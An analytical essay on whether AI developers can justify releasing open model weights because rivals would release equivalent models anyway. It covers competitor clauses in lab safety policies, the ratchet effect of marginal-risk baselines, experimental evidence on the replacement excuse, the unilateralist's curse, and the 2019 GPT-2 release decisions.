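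OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and the European Union, has no clause about rivals. It leaves the older framework in force, so that framework's clause about rivals still applies. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it would revise the older framework. It also reported that it had paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, without making the pause conditional on what rivals did.

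Anthropic has made its commitments depend more on what its rivals do. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. In explaining the change, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

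Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out its new terms in an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in version 3.4, effective from July. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the policy, summarises version 3.0 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On his reading, Anthropic firmly commits to holding back only if it is in the lead, and if competitors have strong safety measures, it plans to at least match them unless it makes a considerable effort and fails. He thinks Anthropic has also dropped its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, so he takes the change to affect release as well as development.

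The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and says the policy was never as binding as it looked. Earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone resembles the claim that a worse actor will release a model if we do not. Mowshowitz quotes the company as arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This justifies continuing only if the others would carry on and Anthropic's continued development makes the outcome better, perhaps because it produces safety methods that others adopt. A developer could accept that reasoning about training and still refuse to publish weights, since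 it can pause training later but cannot take back a release.

OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its framework, which does not commit the company to publishing one. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed concerns similar to Anthropic's and suggested that no single company can slow development unless regulators step in.

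### The ratchet

A rule that compares each model with the latest release has a weakness that is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose developers may publish any model that is no more than 5 per cent more capable, at some dangerous task, than the best open model available. One developer publishes a model that is exactly 5 per cent better. The next developer compares its own model with that one, and so on. After ten releases, the capability open to the public has grown by a factor of

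1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

which is an increase of about 63 per cent. Had the first developer tried to publish the tenth model straight away, it would have failed the test by a wide margin. After fifteen releases the capability has more than doubled, and every developer has followed the rule.

Harm may grow less smoothly than capability. Suppose an amateur can carry out an attack once the capability is 50 per cent above its starting level. The eighth release brings it to about 48 per cent above that level, and the ninth to about 55. The ninth release makes the attack feasible for amateurs, even though its result under the test is the same as for each of the previous eight.

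Real tests don't measure capability on such a simple scale, which probably makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their results are uncertain by several percentage points. A developer that treats differences within the margin of error as zero can allow a series of small increases without ever deciding to. The closest rival may also differ from test to test. On most of the biology tests, some open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, but a model that comes near the top on every test may be more useful than any single rival. Now that gpt-oss is public, it is part of the baseline for the next developer to release a model.

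The OpenAI researchers themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could otherwise push the frontier to High or Critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements".

But a test that ignored existing models would also be flawed. Withholding a model no better than one people have already downloaded takes nothing away from attackers, and it may deprive researchers of a model that is easier to study, or a hospital of one it can run on its own machines. The tenth developer in the example can't undo the nine earlier releases. It can only choose between an increase of 55 per cent and one of 63 per cent, so it would be wrong to hold it responsible for the whole 63 per cent. The ratchet shows that a rule can measure each release correctly and still be a bad rule for everyone to follow.

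One solution is to compare every new model with the same baseline. OpenAI does this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", even if better tools have appeared since. In the example, if developers agreed that no open model should be more than 30 per cent above the original level, the first five releases would pass, with the fifth about 28 per cent above it, and the sixth would fail at about 34 per cent.

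A fixed baseline stops the ratchet only if every developer keeps to it. If one ignores the limit and publishes the sixth model anyway, the others must withhold models that would change nothing, which the marginal-risk test was meant to prevent. OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. It judges whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with the 2021 baseline, and uses the marginal-risk clause to decide whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. A High model therefore stays classified as High even when the public already has ten like it, but the ratchet can continue because the safeguards can still be weakened.

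A cumulative baseline would instead add up what successive releases have contributed since a chosen date and count the total against a shared allowance. Developers could renew the allowance when defences had improved, for example after software companies had fixed the flaws that the latest models could find. Someone would have to keep the count and decide when defences were good enough. Developers would also have a reason to rush, since whoever published early would use up the allowance. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* acknowledges that its method can show where developers need to coordinate but cannot make them do so. Without such coordination, Özcan and colleagues write, one company can judge a model too dangerous to open while another publishes it with minimal evaluation. Inevitabilists could cite this to support their forecast, but Özcan and colleagues conclude that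 developers need common standards.

### Available now or available soon

So far the comparisons have been with models that anyone can download and test. The results may be uncertain, as they were for gpt-oss, but more testing can reduce the uncertainty. Outsiders can't test a model that a rival company is expected to release soon, and the company may not yet have decided whether to release it.

Counting expected models can reverse the result of the test. Suppose a developer's model is 20 per cent better than the best open one and the limit is still 5 per cent, so the model fails. If the developer expects a rival to release a model 15 per cent better than today's best open one within six months, and uses that as the baseline, its own model is only about 4 per cent ahead and passes. Even if the forecast is right, attackers get most of the improvement up to six months early. If it is wrong,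 they have a capability that nobody else was going to give them, and the developer can't withdraw it.

Such forecasts can be reasonable. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, too late for SecureBio to test them, so the baseline changed before the study was finished. A forecast that new Chinese models would soon appear would have been correct, and past gaps between closed and open models can help to estimate the timing. But the new models' scores on the biology tests would still have been a guess. Wallace and colleagues used only models that were already public, and OpenAI requires confirmation before it acts on a rival's conduct. A developer that relies on a forecast instead may never learn whether it was right, because the rival will decide knowing that the first model is already out.

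## The reply that the argument makes itself true

Rival developers try to predict each other's decisions, and these predictions can change what they decide. If a developer becomes more willing to publish because it expects others to, its rivals have more reason to expect a release and become more willing too. Eventually one publishes, as predicted, even though all of them might have held back if each had expected the others to. Critics of the inevitability argument conclude that premise 2, that another developer will choose to publish, may be true partly because developers believe it.

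Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, describe a similar pattern among officials who take bribes. Someone who wants to get a permit illegally needs only one corrupt official. An official who is fairly sure that a colleague would take the bribe may see little point in refusing it, and if enough officials think this way, a large share of them end up corrupt. Similarly, a model becomes public if just one developer releases it.

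### Ten developers who decide independently

Suppose ten developers can each build an equivalent model, and each decides independently and publishes with probability p. For any one of them, the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is

1 − (1 − p)⁹

| Chance that each developer publishes (p) | Chance that at least one of the other nine does |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 61% |
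| 30% | 96% |

This seems at first to help the inevitability argument. At p = 0.3, every developer is more likely to withhold the model than to publish it, yet each can be 96 per cent sure that somebody else will publish. The prediction can be reliable even if no rival is reckless or especially keen to publish, and no developer makes an error of judgment.

But the inevitability argument may itself help determine p. Suppose developers who had never heard the argument would publish with a probability of 0.05, and hearing it raises this to 0.3. The chance that a given developer is pivotal, because nobody else would publish, then falls from 63 per cent to 4 per cent. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release would probably change nothing, but this is true mainly because the others have accepted the same argument. If p was already 0.3 because developers wanted customers or prestige,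 the argument only described the existing situation, and the critics' reply fails.

### Two stable outcomes

Developers who respond to each other don't decide independently, so the calculation needs to change. Suppose each of the ten values the benefit of publishing at 1 and the harm from the model becoming public at 2. Each follows the inevitability argument by counting the harm only if its own release is pivotal. It then publishes if

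2 × (chance that nobody else publishes) < 1

which means that it publishes whenever it thinks a rival release is more likely than not.

If all ten developers expect the others to hold back, each believes that its own release would bring a benefit of 1 but cause a harm of 2 that would not otherwise happen. They all hold back, and their expectation proves correct. If all ten expect the others to publish, each thinks the harm will happen anyway and counts only the benefit. They all publish, and again their expectation proves correct. Both outcomes are stable because no developer would want to change its decision if the other nine kept to theirs.

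The developers would all prefer general restraint, which gives each of them 0, to general release, which gives each of them 1 − 2 = −1. But once they expect the others to release, none of them can bring about restraint alone. As with the ratchet, the decisions to release cause harm together, even though each one adds none given the others.

A small change in expectations can move the group from one outcome to the other. In this example, the tipping point is where (1 − p)⁹ = ½, or p ≈ 0.074. If each developer thinks every rival has a 7 per cent chance of publishing, all ten hold back; at 8 per cent, all ten publish. The tipping point rises to about 29 per cent with three developers instead of ten, and to about 23 per cent with ten developers and a harm valued at 10 instead of 2. Restraint is therefore most fragile when many developers can build the model and think the harm only slightly exceeds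 the benefit. One person repeatedly saying in public that release is inevitable could be enough to make such a group publish.

### A developer that would publish regardless

Now suppose one of the ten would publish regardless of what the others did, perhaps on principle. For the other nine, someone else is certain to publish, so premise 2 is true whatever they believe. They can still affect the timing. If the determined publisher needs another nine months to train its model, the others can give defenders those nine months by holding back. The dispute is then about premise 3, that the replacement would come soon.

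This limit matters more as more developers become capable. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being a determined publisher, there is a 37 per cent chance that nine rivals include at least one, and a 79 per cent chance that thirty do. As training costs fall and the number of capable developers grows, restraint is likely to break down eventually, even if most developers sincerely favour it.

The determined publisher also has to be able to build the model in question and willing to publish it. EleutherAI, for instance, would not publish models of unprecedented size. The existence of a group that publishes everything it can build is therefore little evidence that someone else would have released a model that only three companies can afford to train.

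Suspecting that such a developer exists can have the same effect as its existence. Suppose developers value the harm at 1.5 instead of 2, and each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that any given rival would publish regardless. Each then puts its chance of being pivotal at no more than 63 per cent. The expected harm is at most 1.5 × 0.63 ≈ 0.95, which is less than the benefit of 1, so all ten publish, even if none of them would have published regardless. Nobody could tell from the ten releases that the suspicion was wrong.

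### Experiments with mice and donations

Falk and colleagues tested in Bonn whether people behave this way. They recruited 252 people, mostly undergraduates, and showed them a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. The 124 people who decided alone could save a young, healthy mouse and receive nothing, or have it killed and receive €10. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, each group responsible for eight mice. Anyone in a group who chose killing received €10, and a single such choice killed all eight mice. Nobody knew what the others had chosen. The subjects learned only afterwards that the mice were left over from animal breeding and that laboratories would normally have gassed them.

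Of those deciding alone, 46.0 per cent chose to kill, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. The difference is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). At least one person in every group chose to kill, so all the mice in the group condition died.

People in groups also estimated the chance that all seven others had chosen to save the mice, which would make their own decision pivotal. The lower their estimate, the more likely they were to kill (a rank correlation of −0.54). Still, 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that they were not pivotal refused the money. Falk and colleagues take this as a sign that some people follow a moral rule whether or not it affects the outcome.

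Every mouse in the groups died, but nearly all would have died even if people in groups had behaved exactly like those deciding alone. Of those deciding alone, 46 per cent chose to kill. At that rate, the chance that a group of eight would contain at least one killer is 1 − 0.54⁸, or more than 99 per cent. On this comparison, the excuse changed what individuals did but hardly affected how many mice died.

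However, a person deciding alone was responsible for one mouse, not eight. Falk and colleagues estimate from their statistical model that only 8.9 per cent would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had decided alone. At that rate, about 47 per cent of the groups would have spared their mice, so the excuse would account for many of the deaths. This estimate depends on assumptions about how people's moral reluctance varies, and the team did not check it by having one person decide about eight mice.

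In the same model, the outcome depends heavily on the size of the group. For groups of three, Falk and colleagues find three outcomes in which people's expectations match what the others do, with 14.0, 65.6 or 85.5 per cent choosing to kill. The middle one is a tipping point between the other two. For groups of eight, they find only one such outcome, in which almost everyone kills except those who refuse on principle.

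The team repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone could keep €10 or give the charity €15. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if all eight gave up their €10, and nothing if even one kept it. In another version, group members decided one after another, knowing what those before them had chosen. Everyone in the groups, and 79 of the 121 people deciding alone, then unexpectedly faced the same choice again.

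| Share keeping the €10 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 39.7% | Less than one point higher |
| In groups, at the same time | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In groups, one after another | 72.1% | 86.3% |

Before the second round, people in groups learned whether anyone had destroyed the donation, and more of them then kept the money. They had at first greatly overestimated their own influence. Given how people chose in the first round of simultaneous decisions, the chance that all seven others would give was about 0.2 per cent, and average estimates were far higher. The team also paid 87 outsiders to make accurate estimates, and theirs were about as high as the subjects', so the subjects were probably not distorting their beliefs to excuse themselves. If AI developers are similar, they may at first overestimate what they can achieve by holding back, and then hold back less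 as they see others publish.

The version in which people decided in turn is closest to AI development, because developers can see which models are already public. About a third of the 87 people who found the donation intact kept the money, compared with all but eight of the 153 who found that someone had already destroyed it. The effect is large, but those 153 people knew the donation was gone and did not have to predict it, as would a developer whose rival had already published an equivalent model.

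### Social norms and the excuse

People may use the excuse less when those around them clearly regard the act as wrong. In the working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Bartling and Özdemir described a series of experiments on the "replacement excuse", the claim that "if I don't do it, someone else will". They reported that people did not use it when a social norm classed the selfish action as immoral. When there was no such norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could have done so in their place.

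The published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), says only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's influence, so relying on the stronger 2017 wording would be unwise. Even the weaker claim gives developers a reason to try to agree on norms, because a norm could reduce p directly and also make each developer less likely to expect the others to release.

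AI had no such norm in 2019, and its established norm favoured publishing. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had damaged academic openness by withholding GPT-2. People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision. By the end of the year the two sides had not agreed on any firm norms.

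### From students to companies

The experiments show that whether people do something they think is wrong can depend on what they expect others to do, but they can't show how strong this effect is in AI companies. The subjects were mostly students who acted anonymously for €10, while a company decides under its own name, with input from managers, lawyers and investors. A company can also announce its intentions and try to influence its rivals, which the subjects were not allowed to do.

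The rewards also differ, because a person in Bonn received the same €10 however many others chose to take it, while a company's earnings from publishing depend on what its rivals publish. Supporters of open weights also think that publishing does good, so a developer that cites the inevitability argument may not be looking for an excuse. Because the groups' decisions took effect at the same time, the experiments cannot show whether people would hold back to delay a harm that they couldn't prevent.

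Researchers can also misidentify the cause of such an effect. In 2013 two of the three researchers behind the Bonn experiments published a well-known study suggesting that markets erode moral values. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* reproduces the main result but, after adding further treatments, attributes it to repeated play rather than markets. That criticism doesn't apply to the main mouse experiment, in which everyone decided once. In the charity experiment, people deciding alone barely changed when they repeated the choice, so repetition by itself doesn't explain the increase in groups. But a company's motives will be harder to separate than the two causes in the market study, which took further treatments to separate even in a laboratory.

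### Profit and state policy

Supporters of open release can answer that their rivals publish for reasons unrelated to this argument. A company that trails the leaders may publish to win users and prestige, and a government may encourage its developers to publish so that other countries depend on their models. *Open Weight Durability* explains open releases in roughly this way. If this is correct, p is high for reasons that an American developer can't change by holding back, because a Chinese company with a commercial reason and official approval to publish would do so anyway.

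This answer leaves the critics' reply weak against any rival the answer describes. But developers who seek profit still influence each other. Once a rival gives away a comparable model, a company cannot charge as much for its own, so it loses less by publishing it. Companies can all end up releasing their models this way, even if nobody uses the inevitability argument as an excuse. Profit can also give companies a reason to withhold their models, as when several laboratories matched GPT-3 without publishing their weights.

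Governments also react to each other. The American plan to encourage open weights is partly a response to the popularity of Chinese models, and Ramaswamy and Perault blame earlier talk of American restrictions for part of China's lead. If they are right, American developers' expectations of their own government affected which country led in open models. Governments may therefore be able to negotiate changes to a policy that looks fixed to a single developer.

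The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that criticised OpenAI over GPT-2, also treated developers' decisions as influencing one another. It argued that a respected organisation that withholds a model "endangers the open publication norms" of the field, and that private laboratories already have reasons not to publish data and code that may contain proprietary information. EFF wanted more openness, but its worry depends on the same mechanism as the critics' reply, since one developer's restraint would make restraint more common among the others. Someone who accepts this can't also say that holding back has no effect on rivals.

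### What would tell the explanations apart

Developers' stated reasons are the most obvious evidence. In May 2019 OpenAI listed the likelihood that others would publish among its reasons for releasing a larger GPT-2, and the Brown students published their copy partly because they thought anyone could make one. These statements show that expectations about others affect decisions, but not how much, because OpenAI and the students also gave other reasons. Stated reasons may also differ from the real ones. A company that publishes for profit may prefer to say that release was inevitable, and one that acted on the forecast may prefer to talk about its generosity.

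Developers' behavior when a leader holds back is better evidence, and the GPT-2 case provides some. In May 2019 Hugging Face released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 models, discussed the ethics of the decision, and chose not to release the large GPT-2 model. The company runs a site for sharing open models, so it was not opposed to openness in principle. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also withheld the larger versions of their text generator, Grover, when they announced it that month. According to OpenAI, both teams had explicitly adopted staged release approaches similar to its own.

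OpenAI had an interest in showing that others were following its example. Hugging Face might also have held back because of its own worries about misuse, whatever OpenAI had done. A decision by AI21 Labs, an AI start-up, is stronger evidence that one developer's restraint depended on another's. That summer it released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". It used the size of the models others had published as its own limit, so if they had published larger ones, the same reasoning would have allowed AI21 to do so too.

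Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, nearly became the developer who publishes regardless. He announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July 2019, but invited people to change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, persuaded him not to, after an hour's conversation with OpenAI had failed to. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy explained that his main concern was no longer GPT-2 itself. He expected that someone would one day build something truly dangerous, and he thought researchers needed to accept safety norms before then. If they penalised one another for delaying releases, he wrote, there would be "a race to the bottom in terms of safety precautions".

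Leahy was therefore thinking about how his decision would affect what others expected and did, an effect that the inevitability argument leaves out. But he gave up little by holding back, because his copy was much weaker than the original, as he reported in an *Addendum*. On one standard test, where a lower score is better, it scored 109.47 against 8.63 for GPT-2, and he thought it less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. He still thought that it could help someone build a stronger model, and that publishing it would undermine his message. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on his essay called the decision purely symbolic.

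*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on GPT-2, lists these decisions alongside the release by the Brown students. It also concedes that motivated people could replicate the results whether or not OpenAI published the rest, because smaller versions and a description of the model were already public. So the restraint of 2019 spread to several organisations but not all, and it concerned a model that was cheap to copy. This is some evidence that general restraint can take hold for a time, but it doesn't show that the restraint would have lasted.

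Conditional pledges would be a more direct test. A developer could promise to withhold a particular model as long as every other developer capable of building it did the same. A developer that publishes only because it expects others to would give up almost nothing by making this promise. If a rival publishes, as it expects, the promise no longer binds it. If no rival does, it withholds the model, which is what it says it would have preferred. A developer that refuses the pledge probably has some other reason to publish, such as profit or a belief that open models are good in themselves. But it might also refuse because it could not check whether rivals were keeping their promises, so a refusal would not be conclusive unless the pledge came with a way to check.

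Anthropic's commitments about competitors are conditional in a similar way, but they govern its own development and deployment, not the publication of weights.

A change in Chinese policy could provide another test. Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced models. If it imposed them, American developers that publish only because they expect equivalent Chinese releases would have a reason to stop. Developers that publish for profit or influence might publish more, since they would face less competition.

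## The reply from the unilateralist's curse

A harmful release can become likely even if developers ignore each other and have no selfish motives. In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this requires only several well-meaning people who can each act alone and who disagree about whether acting would do good.

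One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits there. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin's decision was enough to cause this, no matter how many other landowners had decided against importing rabbits.

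The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders each guess what an item is worth, and the one with the highest guess wins. If the guesses are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

### How honest mistakes add up

Suppose N developers can each release an equivalent model. The release has a true value to the world, V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*, so each developer relies on an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent of each other, and each developer releases its model if its estimate is above zero.

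If V* is negative, a developer releases by mistake only when its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, that is, when d is greater than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that a given developer makes this mistake is then

p = 1 − F(−V*)

Each developer holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one of them releases is therefore

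P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The earlier calculation with ten developers used the same formula, but here p comes from honest misjudgement rather than a wish to publish.

If V* = −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then F(1) is about 0.84, so p is about 0.16. A lone developer would decide correctly 84 per cent of the time. The chance of a harmful release is about 50 per cent with four developers, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

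The group would almost never make the opposite mistake of withholding a beneficial model. If V* were +1, each developer would again have a 16 per cent chance of misjudging it, but the world would lose the benefit only if all five misjudged it, which has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. So even though each developer is equally likely to err in either direction, the group is much more likely to err towards release.

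None of the developers in the model is reckless, selfish or biased. If they averaged their estimates, the errors would tend to cancel out, and a larger group would do better. But the highest estimate gets worse as the group grows, exceeding the true value on average by about 1.2 with five developers and 1.5 with ten.

### A better forecast and a worse judgement

Supporters of the inevitability argument can use the unilateralist's curse as a reason to expect a release even without a profit motive, national rivalry or developers' expectations of each other. A developer can hold back for good reasons and still expect somebody else to judge wrongly that the release is worthwhile. How confident it can be of this depends on how harmful the release would be.

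| True value of the release | Chance that a given developer releases | Chance that at least one of four others does | Chance that at least one of nine others does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 96% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 79% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

The forecast is most reliable for releases that do only a little harm. Few developers would misjudge a very harmful release, so someone else is much less likely to release it. The likelihood depends on the harm relative to the typical error. If errors were twice as large, a release with a value of −2 would be as likely as one with a value of −1 is in the table. Developers may well make errors that large about a new kind of model, since they have little experience to go on.

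The same model gives a developer reason to distrust its own decision. The developer about to release first is probably the one that most underestimates the harm or overestimates the benefit. If it defends the release by saying that someone was bound to misjudge the matter sooner or later, it has probably misjudged the matter itself.

Other developers' decisions to hold back are also evidence about whether a release would be good. Suppose the true values of releases follow a standard normal distribution centred on zero, so that before anyone looks closely, a release is as likely to be good as bad. A developer then studies its model and estimates its release value at +1. Because high estimates are usually too high, its best guess should be half of that, +0.5. It then learns that three equally well-informed developers each made a negative estimate and held back. Its best guess should now fall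 to about −0.4, so it should hold back as well.

The three developers' restraint also counts against the forecast that they will release the model, since they could have done so and didn't. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a blog post, combines the two points in an example about someone deciding whether to write a paper. Her choice matters only if nobody else would write it, so she considers that case. But then all the others must think the paper is a bad idea, and she has no reason to think she is wiser than they are. Similarly, a developer's release does little good or harm if others would release the model anyway. It matters a great deal if they wouldn't, but then their judgement counts against it.

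The strength of this evidence depends on why the other developers held back. A company that has not finished training its model has made no judgement about releasing it. The laboratories that matched GPT-3 and kept their weights private may have done so only to sell access. Their restraint was evidence that they would not publish, which is relevant to premise 2, but it was weak evidence of whether publishing would do harm.

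The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar decision. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere could discover the same thing, but at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. He had been right that others could make the discovery (premise 1 of the inevitability argument) but wrong about how close a dangerous rival was to using it (premise 3).

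### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways of doing this.

The developers can deliberate together, sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This corrects errors in their judgments, but it takes time, and they may not know who else is able to act. Sharing the evidence can also be dangerous, because a developer that explained exactly how its model helps with a cyberattack would give away part of what it was trying to withhold. Even after discussing all the evidence, people often still disagree.

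**Adjusting the estimate.** A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what the release would be worth if everybody else had decided against it. With true values spread around zero as before, the only developer able to release a model should do so whenever its estimate is above zero. If there are two, each should release only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, the threshold rises to 1. With V* = −1, this higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of the four releases the model from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. It seldom prevents a good release, since with V* = +1 at least one of them still releases the model 94 per cent of the time.

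These thresholds assume that the developers know how many of them there are, how large their errors usually are, and that the others are applying the same rule. People also seem to find this kind of reasoning hard. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2007) describes overbidding in auctions as one of the most robust and persistent departures from theory in experimental economics. *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* (Louis, 2025) reports an experiment in which many participants had trouble reasoning about hypothetical cases, and a similar share overlooked the link between other people's actions and what those people know. A developer who overlooks that link would learn nothing from a rival's decision not to release a model.

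Developers can also keep their own opinions but follow a rule that determines who acts. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one party would work, even if it chose the tallest person, because one person's errors are as likely to favour caution as action. A majority vote is better. With five developers and a true value of release of V* = −1, a majority would wrongly favour release about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when each can act alone. If a vote is impossible, each developer can try to predict the result and act on that prediction.

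Scientists have used such rules. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the risks together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Deciding who should vote on releasing an AI model is harder. Counting only the developers that can build it leaves out the people it would affect. It also leaves out any developer that judged the project too dangerous and never acquired the ability to carry it out, which biases the vote towards release. If a developer intends to release the model whatever the result, the others may reasonably refuse to let it vote.

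### Connor Leahy's reversal

Connor Leahy's decision about GPT-2 in 2019 involved both deliberation and deference. He was an undergraduate in Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. As Leahy recounts in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), a Google research programme gave him the computing power, and he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on his copy of the full model. He had already released a smaller model, though it was still slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released by then.

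Leahy planned to publish the full-size copy on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He made his case in a much longer essay, which he posted on 6 June. On 13 June, he posted that he had changed his mind.

He spent an hour with OpenAI's staff, including the researcher Jack Clark, and learned more about the possible dangers. He also found that the company had debated the matter more than its announcement suggested. But he changed his decision because of Buck Shlegeris's argument about future safety norms.

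Leahy wrote afterwards that he still stood by most of his original essay. He had changed his decision much more than his opinion of GPT-2, which is what deferring to the group requires. But it isn't obvious which group he deferred to. He said that many of the people who replied to him, perhaps a majority, fully supported publication, so a vote among them might have favoured it. But a vote among those able to publish would probably have opposed it, since none of the other replicators that OpenAI knew of had published a full-size copy.

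During this discussion, Leahy also learned, with OpenAI's help, how weak his copy was. In his *Addendum* he said he had let test material mix with the training data, used measures he didn't fully understand, and taken his published samples from a half-trained model. He had "got cold feet" when he realised what he might have built, and had acted rashly. He said the model's weakness did not affect his main argument.

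Leahy overrated the model, so he had probably overestimated both the harm and the benefit of publishing it. The case is therefore poor evidence that the developer most eager to publish underrates the danger. It is better evidence for deliberation, because Leahy announced his plan more than three weeks ahead, which gave other people time to find an error he had missed and offer an argument he hadn't considered.

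His restraint did not stop the students at Brown University from publishing their replication that August, so one group's decision again outweighed that of several others. The students may not have been wrong to publish. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. When OpenAI published the full model in November, Solaiman and colleagues reported minimal evidence of misuse so far, although they could not rule out misuse by governments and skilled criminals. In a later essay, quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark compared the decision to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be very unlikely to get the timing right.

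### Dissenters who were right

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might be worse off if everyone had followed the principle of conformity in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret account of the American war in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among those people. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also says that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this "embarrassing for our argumentation".

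They offer several answers. People may remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget the larger number who failed. Humanity may have been lucky, since its many bets on science were in a sense one large bet that turned out well. Or people in the past may have deferred to authority so much that the curse usefully counteracted it. If people still defer too much, removing the curse could make matters worse.

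*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds to this last answer by arguing that the pressure to conform has not gone away. People still conform by reflex, stay loyal to their friends and punish dissenters, and finding better ways to do things is already hard. A general principle of conformity would slow progress further. The post accepts that areas such as weapons technology need particular caution, but holds that people in those areas already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are a minor factor.

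This is a good objection to conformity as a general rule. It is weaker against caution about AI models, because the pressure to conform in machine learning has often favoured publication, as OpenAI found in 2019. When it does, a developer who publishes is going along with its peers, so there is no pressure towards restraint for the curse to offset. The dispute over GPT-2 also showed that the dangers of a new model are less well understood than those of a weapon. Some commenters on the post argued that technology's effects are increasingly global and irreversible, so past successes are a poor guide.

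### Institutions that catch mistakes

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it matters in most of life, because societies have built institutions that manage such errors. His example is a researcher who finds a promising molecule for treating malaria but sees signs of possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on anyway, because drug development has many later stages that test for safety. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and most of those ideas fail without doing much damage.

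Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, activities that governments regulate poorly, and new technologies. He placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories. His reasoning suggests that it matters how a model is released. A developer that keeps the weights private can still correct a mistake after release, much as later trials can stop a bad drug. Publishing the weights skips those later checks, though a staged release restores some of them before the final step.

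He also thinks small companies need to worry less than large ones, because a large company can reach so many people at once that regulators may struggle to undo the damage. That reasoning doesn't apply to open weights, because a small developer's model can spread as widely as a large one's.

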